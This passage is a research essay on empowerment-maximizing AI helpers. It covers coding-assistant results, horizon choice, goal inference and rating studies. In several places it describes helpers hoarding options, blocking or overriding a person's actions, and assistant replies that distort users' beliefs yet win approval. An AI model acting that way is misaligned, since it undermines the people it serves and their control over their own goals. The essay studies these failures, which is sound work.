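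For comparison, the researchers trained other assistants to write the next 10 tokens, the next 20, or a random number from 1 to 30. They also tested the original models, both with a 10-token cap and with no cap. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with η = 0.32 for Empower. The researchers tested random lengths with only one of the two simulated programmers.

| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | Trained, 10 tokens | Trained, 20 tokens | Trained, random length | Untrained, capped at 10 | Untrained, no cap |
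|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 8B | 21.8 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 14B | 24.9 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 17.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | 17.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 | – | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 8.6 | – | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 8.8 | – | 6.2 | 8.6 |

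Empower came first in every row. Random lengths did about as well as fixed ones, so varying the length isn't enough, and where a suggestion stops seems to matter. The closest result is in the second row, where Empower leads the capped, untrained model by 2 points and each figure has a standard error of about 1.9.

The original abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a trained baseline, but in the results only the Llama assistant has gains near that size. The two Qwen assistants gain 31% to 107% over fixed-length training. The abstract of the ICML 2026 conference version omits the 192% figure.

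Fixed-length training is also a weak baseline. With Llama 70B as the programmer, it left all but one of the assistants worse than the uncapped, untrained model, and the Llama assistant was worse by about 7 points. An assistant that must always produce the next 20 tokens, without seeing the problem, learns to guess at the programmer's decisions. Empower both removes those guesses from the training data and changes the stopping point, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributes. Cutting each continuation at a random point before the threshold could separate the two effects, because the assistant would still train only on predictable text but would no longer stop at decisions.

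Empower also led in all six pairings on a measure that gives less credit for correct solutions that took more effort. A solution for which the programmer read 200 suggested tokens and wrote 200 would count as 0.89. But Llama 70B, acting as the programmer, accepted a larger share of suggestions from the untrained assistants capped at 10 tokens (54% to 60%) than from Empower (32% to 49%), even though it solved more problems with Empower. People may likewise accept short, harmless suggestions that contribute little to the finished program.

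### The study with 18 programmers

The live study compared Empower, now with η = 4, with an untrained Llama 8B capped at 20 tokens. Each of the 18 participants worked on one of two small Python problems, simulating either a player walking across a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent 25 minutes on the problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

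Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 94%. Eleven of the 18 found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The editor also recorded what people did with the suggestions:

| | Empower | Untrained, capped at 20 tokens |
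|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Multiplying these figures shows that Empower suggested about 9,000 characters of code to each person, and the other assistant about 27,000. People accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. So Empower's acceptance rate was higher because it made fewer suggestions, not because people accepted more of its suggestions in total.

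The deletion figures also partly reflect the length of the suggestions. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the other assistant. Even so, 17 of the 18 said they had to delete Empower's work less often. They may have been judging the number or size of their corrections rather than the share of text they removed.

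The results support the claim that people like an assistant that interrupts less and writes less at a time. They are weaker evidence for Empower's stopping rule, because the assistant it was compared with had no training. The study also reported preference, acceptance and deletion, but not whether people finished the program or how long it took. And after 25 minutes on the problem, participants already knew roughly what they wanted to write, which isn't true at the start of most projects.

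### From 0.32 to 4

The two thresholds produce very different assistants. In the plain-language summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the assistant trains on text "it is confident every human would write". That roughly fits the simulations, where the whole continuation had to be more than 80% likely. But with η = 4, the continuation can include three 50/50 yes-or-no choices in a row, which use 3 bits. A choice among eight equally likely towns on the traveler's booking form also uses 3 bits, so an assistant trained with this threshold would learn to fill in a destination.

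The researchers chose 4 after participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it, so the amount of help people received depended partly on earlier users' preferences. The setting that worked for simulated programmers was not used unchanged for real ones, even though the small programming tasks were similar.

The right threshold also depends on the model that estimates the probabilities. Suppose a better model raises the probability of each routine token from 90% to 99%. At η = 4, the suggestion grows from 26 tokens to 275, though the person's decisions are the same as before. More context can have a similar effect. Ellis and colleagues withheld the programming problem from the model. If a capable model were given the problem, it might assign high probability to most of the solution, and the assistant would then learn to write nearly all of it. A designer who upgrades the model or gives it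 more context therefore has to choose η again.

### Predictable choices that matter

The rule treats predictability as a sign that a person has little at stake, but an older experiment with programmers suggests that this sign is unreliable. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers code from Codex, an early code-writing model, with errors to fix. Highlighting the tokens that Codex had rated least likely was no better than leaving the code unhighlighted, but highlighting those that programmers were most likely to edit made people faster and their changes more targeted.

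In one example from Vasconcelos and colleagues, the low-probability highlight fell on a function's name, which could have been almost anything and wasn't necessarily wrong. The actual error was a 1 that should have been −1. Highlighting the tokens that people would edit worked better, but that signal came from watching people work on the task, since nine other programmers had corrected the same code beforehand. The study was about how to find mistakes, not when to hand back control, but an assistant that stops at names and continues past a wrong number would have the same weakness.

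In a long project, the usual early choice may be hard to undo later. Suppose 90% of small web applications begin with the same simple database. Choosing it uses 0.15 bits, so the assistant can fill it in even under the strict threshold. A programmer who expects thousands of simultaneous users needs a different database, but may discover the mistake only after months of building on the wrong one. They could have rejected the suggestion, but it looked like routine code. A 15-minute task is too short for such a mistake to waste much work.

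Counting later steps can show that some routine-looking moments are important. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used a random look-ahead to measure how much AI agents influenced what happened later in web tasks. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.112 (the approximation can produce negative values). A model that has already read the password would easily predict the correct entry, yet logging in opens up much more of the site.

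However, a longer look-ahead doesn't tie the score to the task. On a set of tasks in a copy of Reddit, one model had a fairly high score but performed poorly. In 40% of its runs, it went to outside websites, where it had plenty of influence over things that didn't matter. Song and colleagues were measuring the agents' own influence, not training them to help a person.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* tests the gap between influence and usefulness by comparing three scores in random one-step worlds. The scores measure a person's empowerment, their ability to attain their possible goals, and how much their behavior reveals about which goal they hold. The three were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. The worlds excluded the two known causes of disagreement between the scores, including switches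 that serve no goal, so a one-step score can be a poor guide even under favorable conditions.

### Longer tasks

Ellis and colleagues tested their approach only on competitive programming problems and left more general coding to future work. They suggest that it could also let an agent take whole actions that a person would predictably take, such as steps in an application. No 2026 study appears to have trained a helper that way on longer tasks. The closest work also addresses when to hand control back, but uses other signals to decide.

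Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each with an AI agent. They then trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the person would step in. In a user study, participants rated agents with this ability 36.8% higher on usefulness than agents without it. The tasks were short, at seven to nine steps on average.

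People stepped in to fix errors, to get past awkward web pages, and to state preferences they hadn't thought to mention. Some realized they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when the agent was about to buy the wrong one. Guo and colleagues also found four styles of working, from rarely intervening to taking over late and keeping control. An assistant with a single η would treat all of these people alike. Guo and colleagues' method can adapt to each style, but it needs records of people interacting with the agent, which Empower was designed to do without.

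Two programming tools also rely on more than predictability. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that uses its history with a developer to decide when to involve them. Its survey found that developers don't want the same level of control everywhere, and the tool enforces some of their preferences as fixed limits instead of leaving them to the model's judgment. Such a limit could require the agent to ask about the database no matter how predictable the answer was. The assistant in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) asks the programmer directly for design decisions, records them, and ties each one to a description of how the code should behave. It interrupts the programmer on purpose, whereas Ellis and colleagues wanted to avoid interruptions.

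Stopping at the right moment may not be enough. He et al. (2026) point out in *From Control to Foresight* that early decisions in a long task have consequences that are hard to foresee, so a person who approves an agent's work step by step can make short-sighted choices. The agent may have explored many possible paths, but the person sees only the one it proposes. An assistant that stopped before the choice of database would leave the decision to the programmer, but with a one-step score it couldn't tell them how each option would affect the project a year later.

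## Testing a horizon on a worked example

A designer can test a look-ahead on paper before building a helper. The test needs a short list of things the helper might do, an estimate of what each would let the person do later, and a goal that the tester knows and the helper doesn't. It then goes as follows:

1. Fix the length of a step and decide what the state records.
2. Count the outcomes within the person's reach after each action, at every look-ahead, and convert the counts to bits.
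3. Note which action scores highest at each look-ahead, and where the answer changes.
4. Repeat with an average over many look-aheads.
5. Run the helper in simulation at settings on both sides of each change.

### An invented workshop

This example and its numbers are invented. A furniture maker has cut the parts for a chair and wants to finish it. Each time step is one day, and the helper has time for one job today.

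The assistant can tidy the bench, which lets the maker reach 8 outcomes from the first day. It can order a machine, which uses up the budget and leaves 4 outcomes until the machine arrives on day 6, when there are 32. Or it can help glue the chair, which ties up the clamps and parts and leaves 2 outcomes until the chair sells on day 10, when there are 16. By day 20 the maker has had time to catch up on the other jobs and can reach 64 outcomes whichever choice the assistant made.

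| Look-ahead n | Tidy the bench | Order the machine | Glue the chair | Helper's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | tidy |
| 6 | 3 bits | 5 bits | 1 bit | machine |
| 10 | 3 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | machine |
| 20 | 6 bits | 6 bits | 6 bits | no preference |

The choice changes at n = 6 and again at n = 20. The helper acts only once here, so its own discount factor does not affect the choice.

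For the average, suppose the look-ahead comes from a geometric distribution that starts at one step. The chance that it reaches at least d steps is then γ^(d−1), which gives these average scores:

- Tidy: 3 + 3γ¹⁹
- Machine: 2 + 3γ⁵ + γ¹⁹
- Glue: 1 + 3γ⁹ + 2γ¹⁹

| γ | Tidy | Machine | Glue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.000 | 2.094 | 1.006 |
| 0.81 | 3.055 | 3.064 | 1.487 |
| 0.95 | 4.132 | 4.699 | 3.645 |
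| 0.99 | 5.479 | 5.679 | 5.393 |
| 0.999 | 5.944 | 5.966 | 5.935 |

The machine overtakes tidying near γ = 0.81, where the average look-ahead is about five days. Its lead is about 0.57 bits at γ = 0.95, close to its largest, but only 0.02 bits at γ = 0.999, because 98% of the look-aheads at that value reach day 20, where the three choices tie.

No value of n or γ makes the helper glue the chair. The machine scores 1 bit more than gluing for n = 1 to 5, 4 bits more for n = 6 to 9, 1 bit more for n = 10 to 19, and the same after that. Since gluing never scores higher than the machine, no weighted average can favor it. With geometric weights, gluing comes last at every γ between 0 and 1. It beats tidying for n = 10 to 19, but that advantage never outweighs its deficit against tidying over the first nine days.

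### When finishing opens more

Suppose that a craft fair accepts only chairs glued today, and a place at the fair gives the maker 128 outcomes from day 10 on. Gluing then scores 7 bits from n = 10, while the machine scores 5 bits up to n = 19 and 6 bits from n = 20, so the helper glues the chair at every n from 10 on.

The averaged score needs a longer horizon to reach the same answer. Gluing scores higher only when γ is above about 0.945, an average look-ahead of 18 days. At γ = 0.9 the average is ten days, but most of the horizons drawn are shorter than that, and the machine still scores 0.58 bits higher. A designer who found that n = 10 worked and converted it to γ = 0.9 would get a helper that orders the machine.

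Changing the model of what happens after the chair is finished changed the result, and a designer can make such a change by accident. Suppose there is no fair, but the state records which of eight customers buys the chair. The 16 outcomes on day 10 become 128, and gluing becomes the preferred action at n = 10 even though the maker's prospects are the same. It helps to repeat the count with a coarser and a finer state. If the preferred action changes, the designer has to decide what counts as a different outcome before choosing n.

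### Five checks

The workshop suggests a checklist for a real helper.

| Check | Workshop version | A setting fails if the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Distant payoff | The machine, which removes options for five days | obstructs the order when the maker wants it |
| Low-option place | A spray booth with one door | blocks the door or keeps the maker out |
| Completion that closes options | Gluing the chair | delays the gluing |
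| Irreversible loss | A leak above the timber store | lets the timber rot |
| Sweep | All of the above at every n and many values of γ | passes only at isolated settings, or nowhere |

The first two checks need separate trials because a helper can pass one and fail the other. For example, it can support a slow project but still treat a confined space as a trap. In Dead End, a patient helper with a short look-ahead blocked the corridor that the other agent wanted to enter.

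Existing test worlds can miss the third check. In the gridworlds of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, an agent that reaches its goal earns a point, and a new goal appears in another open cell. This suits a study of harm that builds up over time, but reaching a goal never removes any options, so a helper prone to option hoarding could pass. Lunar Lander has the opposite limitation, because the game ends at touchdown. A tester needs at least one goal that, once reached, leaves fewer options while the episode continues.

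For the fourth check, suppose the leak permanently halves the number of outcomes the maker can reach. This lowers the maker's empowerment by 1 bit at every horizon, so even a helper with a short horizon has a reason to fix the roof.

The tester should pair the leak with a loss the maker wants, such as sawing up the last walnut board for the chair. If both remove the same outcomes, the count gives the helper as much reason to stop the saw as to stop the leak.

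The sweep has to be fine enough to find a narrow range of horizons that work. AvE passed both Door and Dead End only at n = 2, which the main experiment didn't include. The comparison of planning discounts in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* covered only two values, 0 and 0.9, so it can't show where between them the behavior changes. A tester should also vary the look-ahead and the helper's discount factor separately.

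### What to record

The results need a baseline. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures harm to a bystander by comparing two helpers in the same world, with the same rules governing how the people behave:

D = J(reference helper) − J(trained helper)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over the run, with later steps discounted. A positive D means the trained helper left the bystander with less influence than the reference helper did. The reference can be a helper that acts at random.

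The same comparison works for the person being helped, with two changes. First, a random helper can also get in the way, so the tester also needs runs in which the helper does nothing, to show whether the person would have been better off alone. Second, the tester shouldn't score the runs by empowerment at the horizon being tested, because a five-day score misses a project that stalls on day 10. The tester knows the person's goal and can record progress toward it instead.

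The first measure is success, meaning whether the person reached the goal within a fixed limit. Time to completion belongs beside it as a separate figure, because combining the two can hide differences in either. Song and colleagues report that on web tasks in a shop's administration pages, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 17.0% of the time and its GPT-4o 14.8%. But o3's successful runs took an average of 20.9 steps, against 15.2 for GPT-4o, and its discounted reward, which combines success and speed, was lower, at 0.060 against 0.069. A tester who saw only the reward would miss that o3 finished more tasks. Average times that leave out failed runs can also mislead, since a helper that makes every difficult project fail can then look fast.

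The coding measure in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* combines success with effort. Each correct program earns

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

and an incorrect one earns nothing. This counts writing a token as five times as much work as reading one. It has no term for waiting, so a helper that stalled a project without producing text would lose no points.

**Blocking** is the number of times the person tries something that fails with the helper present but would have worked without it. In simulation, the tester can find these cases by replaying the same moment without the helper. **Overridden actions** are those that the helper replaces with its own, as the Lunar Lander copilot did. Their timing matters as much as their number. If a helper overrides only 2% of all actions, but those are the last few before each completion, it is keeping the person's options open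 by interfering as they try to finish.

Simulated people also need some ability to adapt. The user and bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* follow fixed rules and never learn to work around the helper. A real furniture maker might start gluing chairs when the helper is out of the room, which would improve the success rate and hide the fault.

### Empowerment scores for language-model agents

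The count used for the workshop requires a list of states, which nobody can make for a web browser or a long conversation. Song and colleagues developed EELMA, which estimates an agent's effective empowerment from transcripts instead. It converts each observation and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then applies the same contrastive method as ESR, with the same kind of geometric look-ahead.

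Song and colleagues set γ to 0.9, which gives an average look-ahead of about ten steps, in a related calculation of the maximum empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Successful runs on their web tasks averaged between 14 and 22 steps, depending on the model and the site. If γ was also 0.9 for those tasks, the average look-ahead covered about half a task or somewhat more, and a randomly drawn look-ahead would reach a payoff 100 steps away about three times in 100,000. The coding assistant Empower uses an even shorter horizon, because its estimate covers only the next action.

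Raising γ alone would not be enough to measure a longer horizon. At γ = 0.99, 82% of draws go beyond 20 steps, and a 20-step transcript has no data for them. The designer needs records that cover the full length of the projects in question. For a helper, those records must also treat the user's messages as the actions, instead of the agent's.

In small text games, where direct calculation is possible, EELMA ranked situations in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Its typical error was between 0.05 and 0.16 bits. Errors of that size would obscure the machine's 0.02-bit lead at γ = 0.999.

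Rewording can make the empowerment estimate inaccurate in some settings. Song and colleagues had a language model describe the same game positions in varied language. The average estimate hardly changed in the gridworld, but in one Tower of Hanoi comparison it fell to 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295. In another of their tests with reworded Hanoi positions, the error was only modest, so it is unclear how reliable the estimator is on them.

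Asking a language model to judge empowerment directly did worse. Given a definition and statistics on what had happened in each state, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced figures 10 to 25 times too high. But the prompt asked for a rating from 0 to 10, and the ratings were compared with values in bits, so part of the gap may be a difference of scale.

Even an accurate estimate of empowerment can be high for the wrong reason. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. EELMA counted this variety as influence, so the weakest models got the highest empowerment scores on retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time. Across 16 pairings of a model with a website, the correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.39. That was higher than for simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited, but a correlation of that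 size could easily arise by chance with only 16 points. A tester can use empowerment scores to flag moments worth inspecting, but still needs a record of whether the person's project got done.

### Whether users' ratings can settle it

Ratings are much easier to collect than the outcomes of long projects, so if people preferred a far-sighted helper, a designer might take that as evidence for its horizon. The best evidence on this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), which studies real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The paper calls a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't their own, or act against their values. This differs from disempowerment as a loss of reachable outcomes.

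Researchers examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for potential harm to users. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which Claude might distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of harm was far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%).

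Users had rated a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was far below average when the transcript showed that users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. It was still above average when the transcript showed that users had adopted false beliefs.

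Approval seems to drop when people discover a bad consequence and to stay high when they don't. The drop is partly built into the method, because Sharma and colleagues used expressed regret as one sign of harm. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Some people may want to hand over certain decisions and be right to do so. The study doesn't show that popular answers are harmful, but it gives a designer good reason not to treat today's rating as a forecast of next month's.

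Training on such ratings may not correct the problem either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had a preference model pick the best. Developers use preference models, which predict the answers people will favor, to train assistants. Choosing from more replies did not much change how common disempowering answers were. The program that graded the replies for disempowerment was inconsistent, so the study could have missed a small effect.

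Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) also consider thumbs-up ratings too superficial to show that an assistant benefits people. Their benchmark, *HumanAgencyBench*, uses 3,000 simulated requests to test six behaviors, including asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. It grades one reply at a time, so it can't reveal a horizon problem. A helper that asked the furniture maker a sensible question every morning could score well on each reply even if the chair remained unassembled.

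A rating can test a look-ahead only if it is collected after the payoffs that the look-ahead is supposed to capture. On day 1 the maker can judge the tidy bench but not the machine, which arrives on day 6, or the sale of the chair on day 10. A better study would randomly assign makers to helpers with different horizons, ask for their opinions on day 20, and record whether they finished the chair. It would also need to follow up with makers who had stopped using the helper, since they may be the ones whose projects it delayed.

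## Does matching a person's plans require knowing their goals?

A trial that gave furniture makers helpers with different horizons might find that no single horizon works best, because one maker's project takes a week and another's takes a year. The designer would then want the helper to fit its horizon to each person. A helper that knew the person's goal could do that, but designers maximize empowerment to avoid estimating goals. The helper may be able to do without the goal, depending on whether it has to find out how long the plan is, which event counts as its end, or what the plan is for.

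### Length, end and purpose

Suppose two gardeners have behaved identically so far. Each has cleared a bed and bought compost. One has a 3-week plan and the other has a 12-week plan. The helper has one free afternoon, in which it can either fit a cover or build a trellis. The cover lets the gardener grow any of 8 things from the first week on. The trellis takes up most of the bed, so the gardener can choose from only 2 things until week 8, but from 32 after that.

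| Look-ahead | Fit the cover | Build the trellis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| 12 weeks | 3 bits | 5 bits |

A rule based only on behavior gives both gardeners the same help, which is wrong for one of them. Changing n or γ or averaging over many horizons doesn't solve this, because every setting still treats them the same. The helper needs some information about each gardener's plan that their actions don't contain.

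This argument applies only where the two kinds of help conflict. If the trellis left room for the cover, the helper could provide both without knowing which length applies, as the robot in Du and colleagues' example opened both useful doors. The helper is also missing little information. If the two lengths are equally likely, learning which one applies takes 1 bit, while identifying one goal cell in a 100-cell maze takes 6.64 bits.

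Matching the length of a person's plan isn't always enough, though. Suppose two other people each have 8 possibilities now and a plan that will take 12 more weeks. One is taking driving lessons, and getting a license will leave her with 32 possibilities. The other is selling a van, which will leave him with 2. A 12-week look-ahead covers both plans, but finishing raises the learner's score by 2 bits and lowers the seller's by 2. So the helper books the learner's driving test but puts off the seller's buyers.

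To help the owner sell the van, the helper has to treat the sale as the end of a plan, not as a loss to prevent. It doesn't have to know why the owner is selling, though the reason matters if something goes wrong. If the buyer backs out, an owner who needs cash might take a lower offer from a dealer, while one who is tired of looking for parking might lend the van to a cousin. A helper that knows only how long the plan lasts and how it ends can look for another buyer or ask the owner.

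### The case for leaving goals out

Cannell argues for modeling only short-term wants, partly because long-term aims converge on the same early steps and partly because people's values drift. This drift makes errors in any model of their values compound, so a helper that accounted for it would treat a person's distant goals as nearly unknown. Maximizing empowerment would then mean preparing for whatever the person turns out to want. Cannell also expects people to become more patient as they get better at predicting and steering the future, reasoning that impatience comes from uncertainty about plans.

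This is a reasonable way to treat wants that nobody can foresee, such as what a person will care about in twenty years. It's less convincing for the gardeners, who know what they are growing. Their helper is uncertain only because it hasn't found out. Cannell's division also still requires the designer to choose a time that separates short-term from long-term wants. And the van owner's plan doesn't converge on empowerment, however far ahead it looks, unless the model includes something the sale makes possible.

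Effective empowerment is another way to avoid labeling goals, because records of past behavior show which outcomes a person tends to bring about. If a gardener has grown 12-week crops for years, the records will include those crops, but γ still determines how much they count. With one-week steps, a random look-ahead reaches 12 weeks or more 31% of the time at γ = 0.9, and only 0.05% of the time at γ = 0.5. Records also provide little information about a project someone is attempting for the first time.

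The person can also say how long the plan will take. An answer of "about three months" settles the choice between the cover and the trellis without revealing what the bed is for.

### Wants that are already in the settings

Some of these methods use more information about wants than their descriptions suggest. Ellis and colleagues set the threshold for their coding assistant in the live study partly by what people in a pilot preferred. A model of someone's behavior contains more still. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for inferring preferences from behavior, and they point out that one reward function always fits:

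r(s, a) = log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s. Anyone who has these probabilities therefore already has a reward, log π(a|s), that explains them perfectly. The coding assistant Empower sums −log₂ of the same kind of probability, so its budget is a running total of this reward, apart from the sign and the base of the logarithm.

However, this reward describes a person's wants poorly, because it fits someone who cares about nothing beyond the next action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that many inference methods make this assumption without saying so. The reward also gives unreliable predictions once circumstances change, and a helper's job is to change them. So a record of behavior carries information about a person's wants, but the helper can't tell from it how far ahead the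 person is looking.

### What watching can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning, the main formal method of goal inference, looks for a reward function that would make a person's recorded behavior sensible. Most versions fix the person's discount factor beforehand. If a method could also infer the discount factor from behavior, an assistant could match its time horizon to a person's by watching them.

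A small example shows the difficulty. Each week, a person chooses between an evening of paid work, worth 1 unit at once, and an evening class that may bring a benefit one step later. In the standard model, people choose the better option more often but not always, and the chance of choosing the class is

1 / (1 + e^(1 − V))

where V is the value of the class, including any later benefit after discounting. Suppose the person chooses the class 69% of the time, which means that V is 1.8. At least three explanations fit:

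| Explanation | Discount factor | Enjoyment of the class | Later benefit | Chooses the class | Chooses it if the benefit takes three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 69% | 61% |
| Impatient | 0.45 | 0 | 4 | 69% | 35% |
| Likes the class | any | 1.8 | 0 | 69% | 69% |

These people would want different help. Getting the benefit immediately instead of a step later is worth 2.2 units to the impatient person, 0.2 to the patient one, and nothing to the one who goes for fun. More data on the same weekly choice would never tell them apart.

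The problem is general. Cao and colleagues prove that for any behavior in which every action has some chance, and for any discount factor γ below 1, a designer can assign whatever long-term value v they like to each situation and still find a reward that fits:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

λ measures how random the person's choices are, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next situation. To keep the behavior and change the horizon, the designer puts in another γ and recalculates r. The ambiguity remains even if γ is known. With ten situations and five actions there are 50 rewards to find, but the behavior supplies only 40 independent numbers.

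Rawat and Rust add another unknown, the person's beliefs about what their actions will lead to. Someone who starts a 12-week job believing it will take 3 weeks behaves like a person with a 3-week plan. Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, which is a strong assumption about anyone's first attempt at a long project.

### Extra evidence that narrows it down

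Economists need discount factors to predict how people will respond to new policies. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that researchers usually fix a plausible value such as 0.95. They study a better method, which uses changes that affect future payoffs but not present ones. In the class example, the college might announce that the benefit will take three steps to arrive instead of one, while the class and the evening's pay stay the same. If attendance falls from 69% to 61%, V has fallen from 1.8 to 1.458. If the helper knows that the person doesn't enjoy the class for its own sake, the ratio of these values is γ², or 0.81, so γ is 0.9.

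Abbring and Daljord prove that, in general, one comparison of this kind narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, if values very close to 1 are excluded, but not always to a single value. It does give a single value for optimal stopping problems, in which a person decides when to end something. That is encouraging for a helper that has to judge whether someone is ready to finish, but the method needs many comparable choices, and the owner sells the van only once. Discounting is harder to infer for people who give extra weight to the present. Their behavior depends on two discount parameters, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) requires at least two such comparisons to find both.

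Watching several people also provides evidence. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, assume that everyone wants the same thing but discounts the future differently. In their smallest test world, with two simulated people, every pair of discount factors they tried could explain the behavior with some reward. About 40% of those rewards worked badly in new tasks. In all three test worlds, with three simulated people, only the true discount factors could explain the behavior.

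This solution is awkward for a helper meant to avoid assumptions about goals, because it can learn three people's horizons only by assuming that they share a goal. If the two gardeners want different crops, pooling their records could make the helper confident in a wrong answer. The simulated people also followed the model exactly, which real people don't.

The most direct attempt with real people is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which inferred a reward and a planning depth together and let the depth change from moment to moment. It used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The program learned one shared reward and a separate way of acting for each of four depths, then learned which depths best matched people's actions in each situation.

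| Share of actions predicted correctly | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on depth | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Depth fixed within each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying people's actions, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The gain from a varying depth suggests that one horizon per person may be too few. But the program that simply copied people's actions predicted them best, so good predictions don't show that the inferred depths are right. Kim and colleagues also chose the candidate depths themselves, which on the highway ran from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. When they retrained the program there, their measure of how people's depth changed near another car agreed only weakly between runs. They also cite large-scale work on route prediction in which a ten-step horizon did at least as well as an infinite one, so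 even a lot of data may not determine the horizon.

Planning depth also differs from the length of a plan. A driver on a six-hour trip may think only a few seconds ahead while overtaking. A helper that set its look-ahead to the driver's inferred planning depth would fail to account for the destination.

### Help that knows the goal

Suppose the helper does know the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, show what happens when an agent combines its own empowerment with a goal that someone else has set. Their score is

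max over p of I(A; S′ | s), provided that E[Q(s, A)] ≥ Q̄

The left side is ordinary n-step empowerment. Q(s, A) is the total reward the agent expects from carrying out the action sequence A and then acting as well as it can. Q̄ is the lowest acceptable average of Q, so the score counts only ways of acting that make enough progress toward the goal. In practice, the designer sets a weight μ. At μ = 0 the agent ignores the goal, and at a very high μ it takes the most direct route to it.

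In their gridworlds, the agent loses a point for each step until it reaches the goal. In a nine-by-nine grid, the agent had an average of 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment when the goal had no weight, and close to none when μ was high enough to force the best route. At μ = 0.25, it still reached the goal every time, taking routes through open areas where it could.

Another grid had a narrow tunnel on the shortest route to a goal at the edge. The result depended on μ:

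| μ | What the agent did at the tunnel |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | stopped at the entrance |
| 0.04 | stopped one cell inside |
| 0.17 | went through and reached the goal |

The agent had complete information about the goal and still hoarded its options at the lower weights. Knowing someone's goal therefore doesn't prevent option hoarding unless the goal also has enough weight. The same is true for the traveler with the one-way ticket. Suppose a helper knows the right town and subtracts μ from the traveler's empowerment for each day left until arrival. Waiting another day keeps 3.17 bits but adds a penalty of μ, so the helper books the trip only if μ is above 3.17. At any lower μ, it makes the same comparison every day and never books.

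Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that an agent that stops short is staying ready for a change of goal. They tested this in 10,000 simulations by moving the goal to a random cell after five to eight steps. An agent that took a roomier detour around a tunnel did no worse than one that headed straight for the first goal, and perhaps slightly better. Any benefit was small, and the comparison counts only the steps after the goal moved. It leaves out the extra steps the detour takes when the goal stays the same, as most people's goals do from one day to the next.

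The agent did better with two possible goals. It took a central route that served both and left it only when it had to choose between them. An assistant could do the same when it has two likely goals in mind and some of the early work suits both. The gardeners' helper, for example, could start by improving the soil.

These agents looked only two to four steps ahead, but they could reach goals that were often much farther away because Q covers the whole remaining route. So if a helper knows the goal, its look-ahead doesn't have to match the length of the plan. The designer has to choose μ instead, which Catenacci Volpi and Polani set by hand. Their agents also protected their own empowerment, not another's. Catenacci Volpi and Polani mention a game companion that could protect the player's empowerment while doing other jobs, but only as a possibility.

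### Hybrids and the moment of commitment

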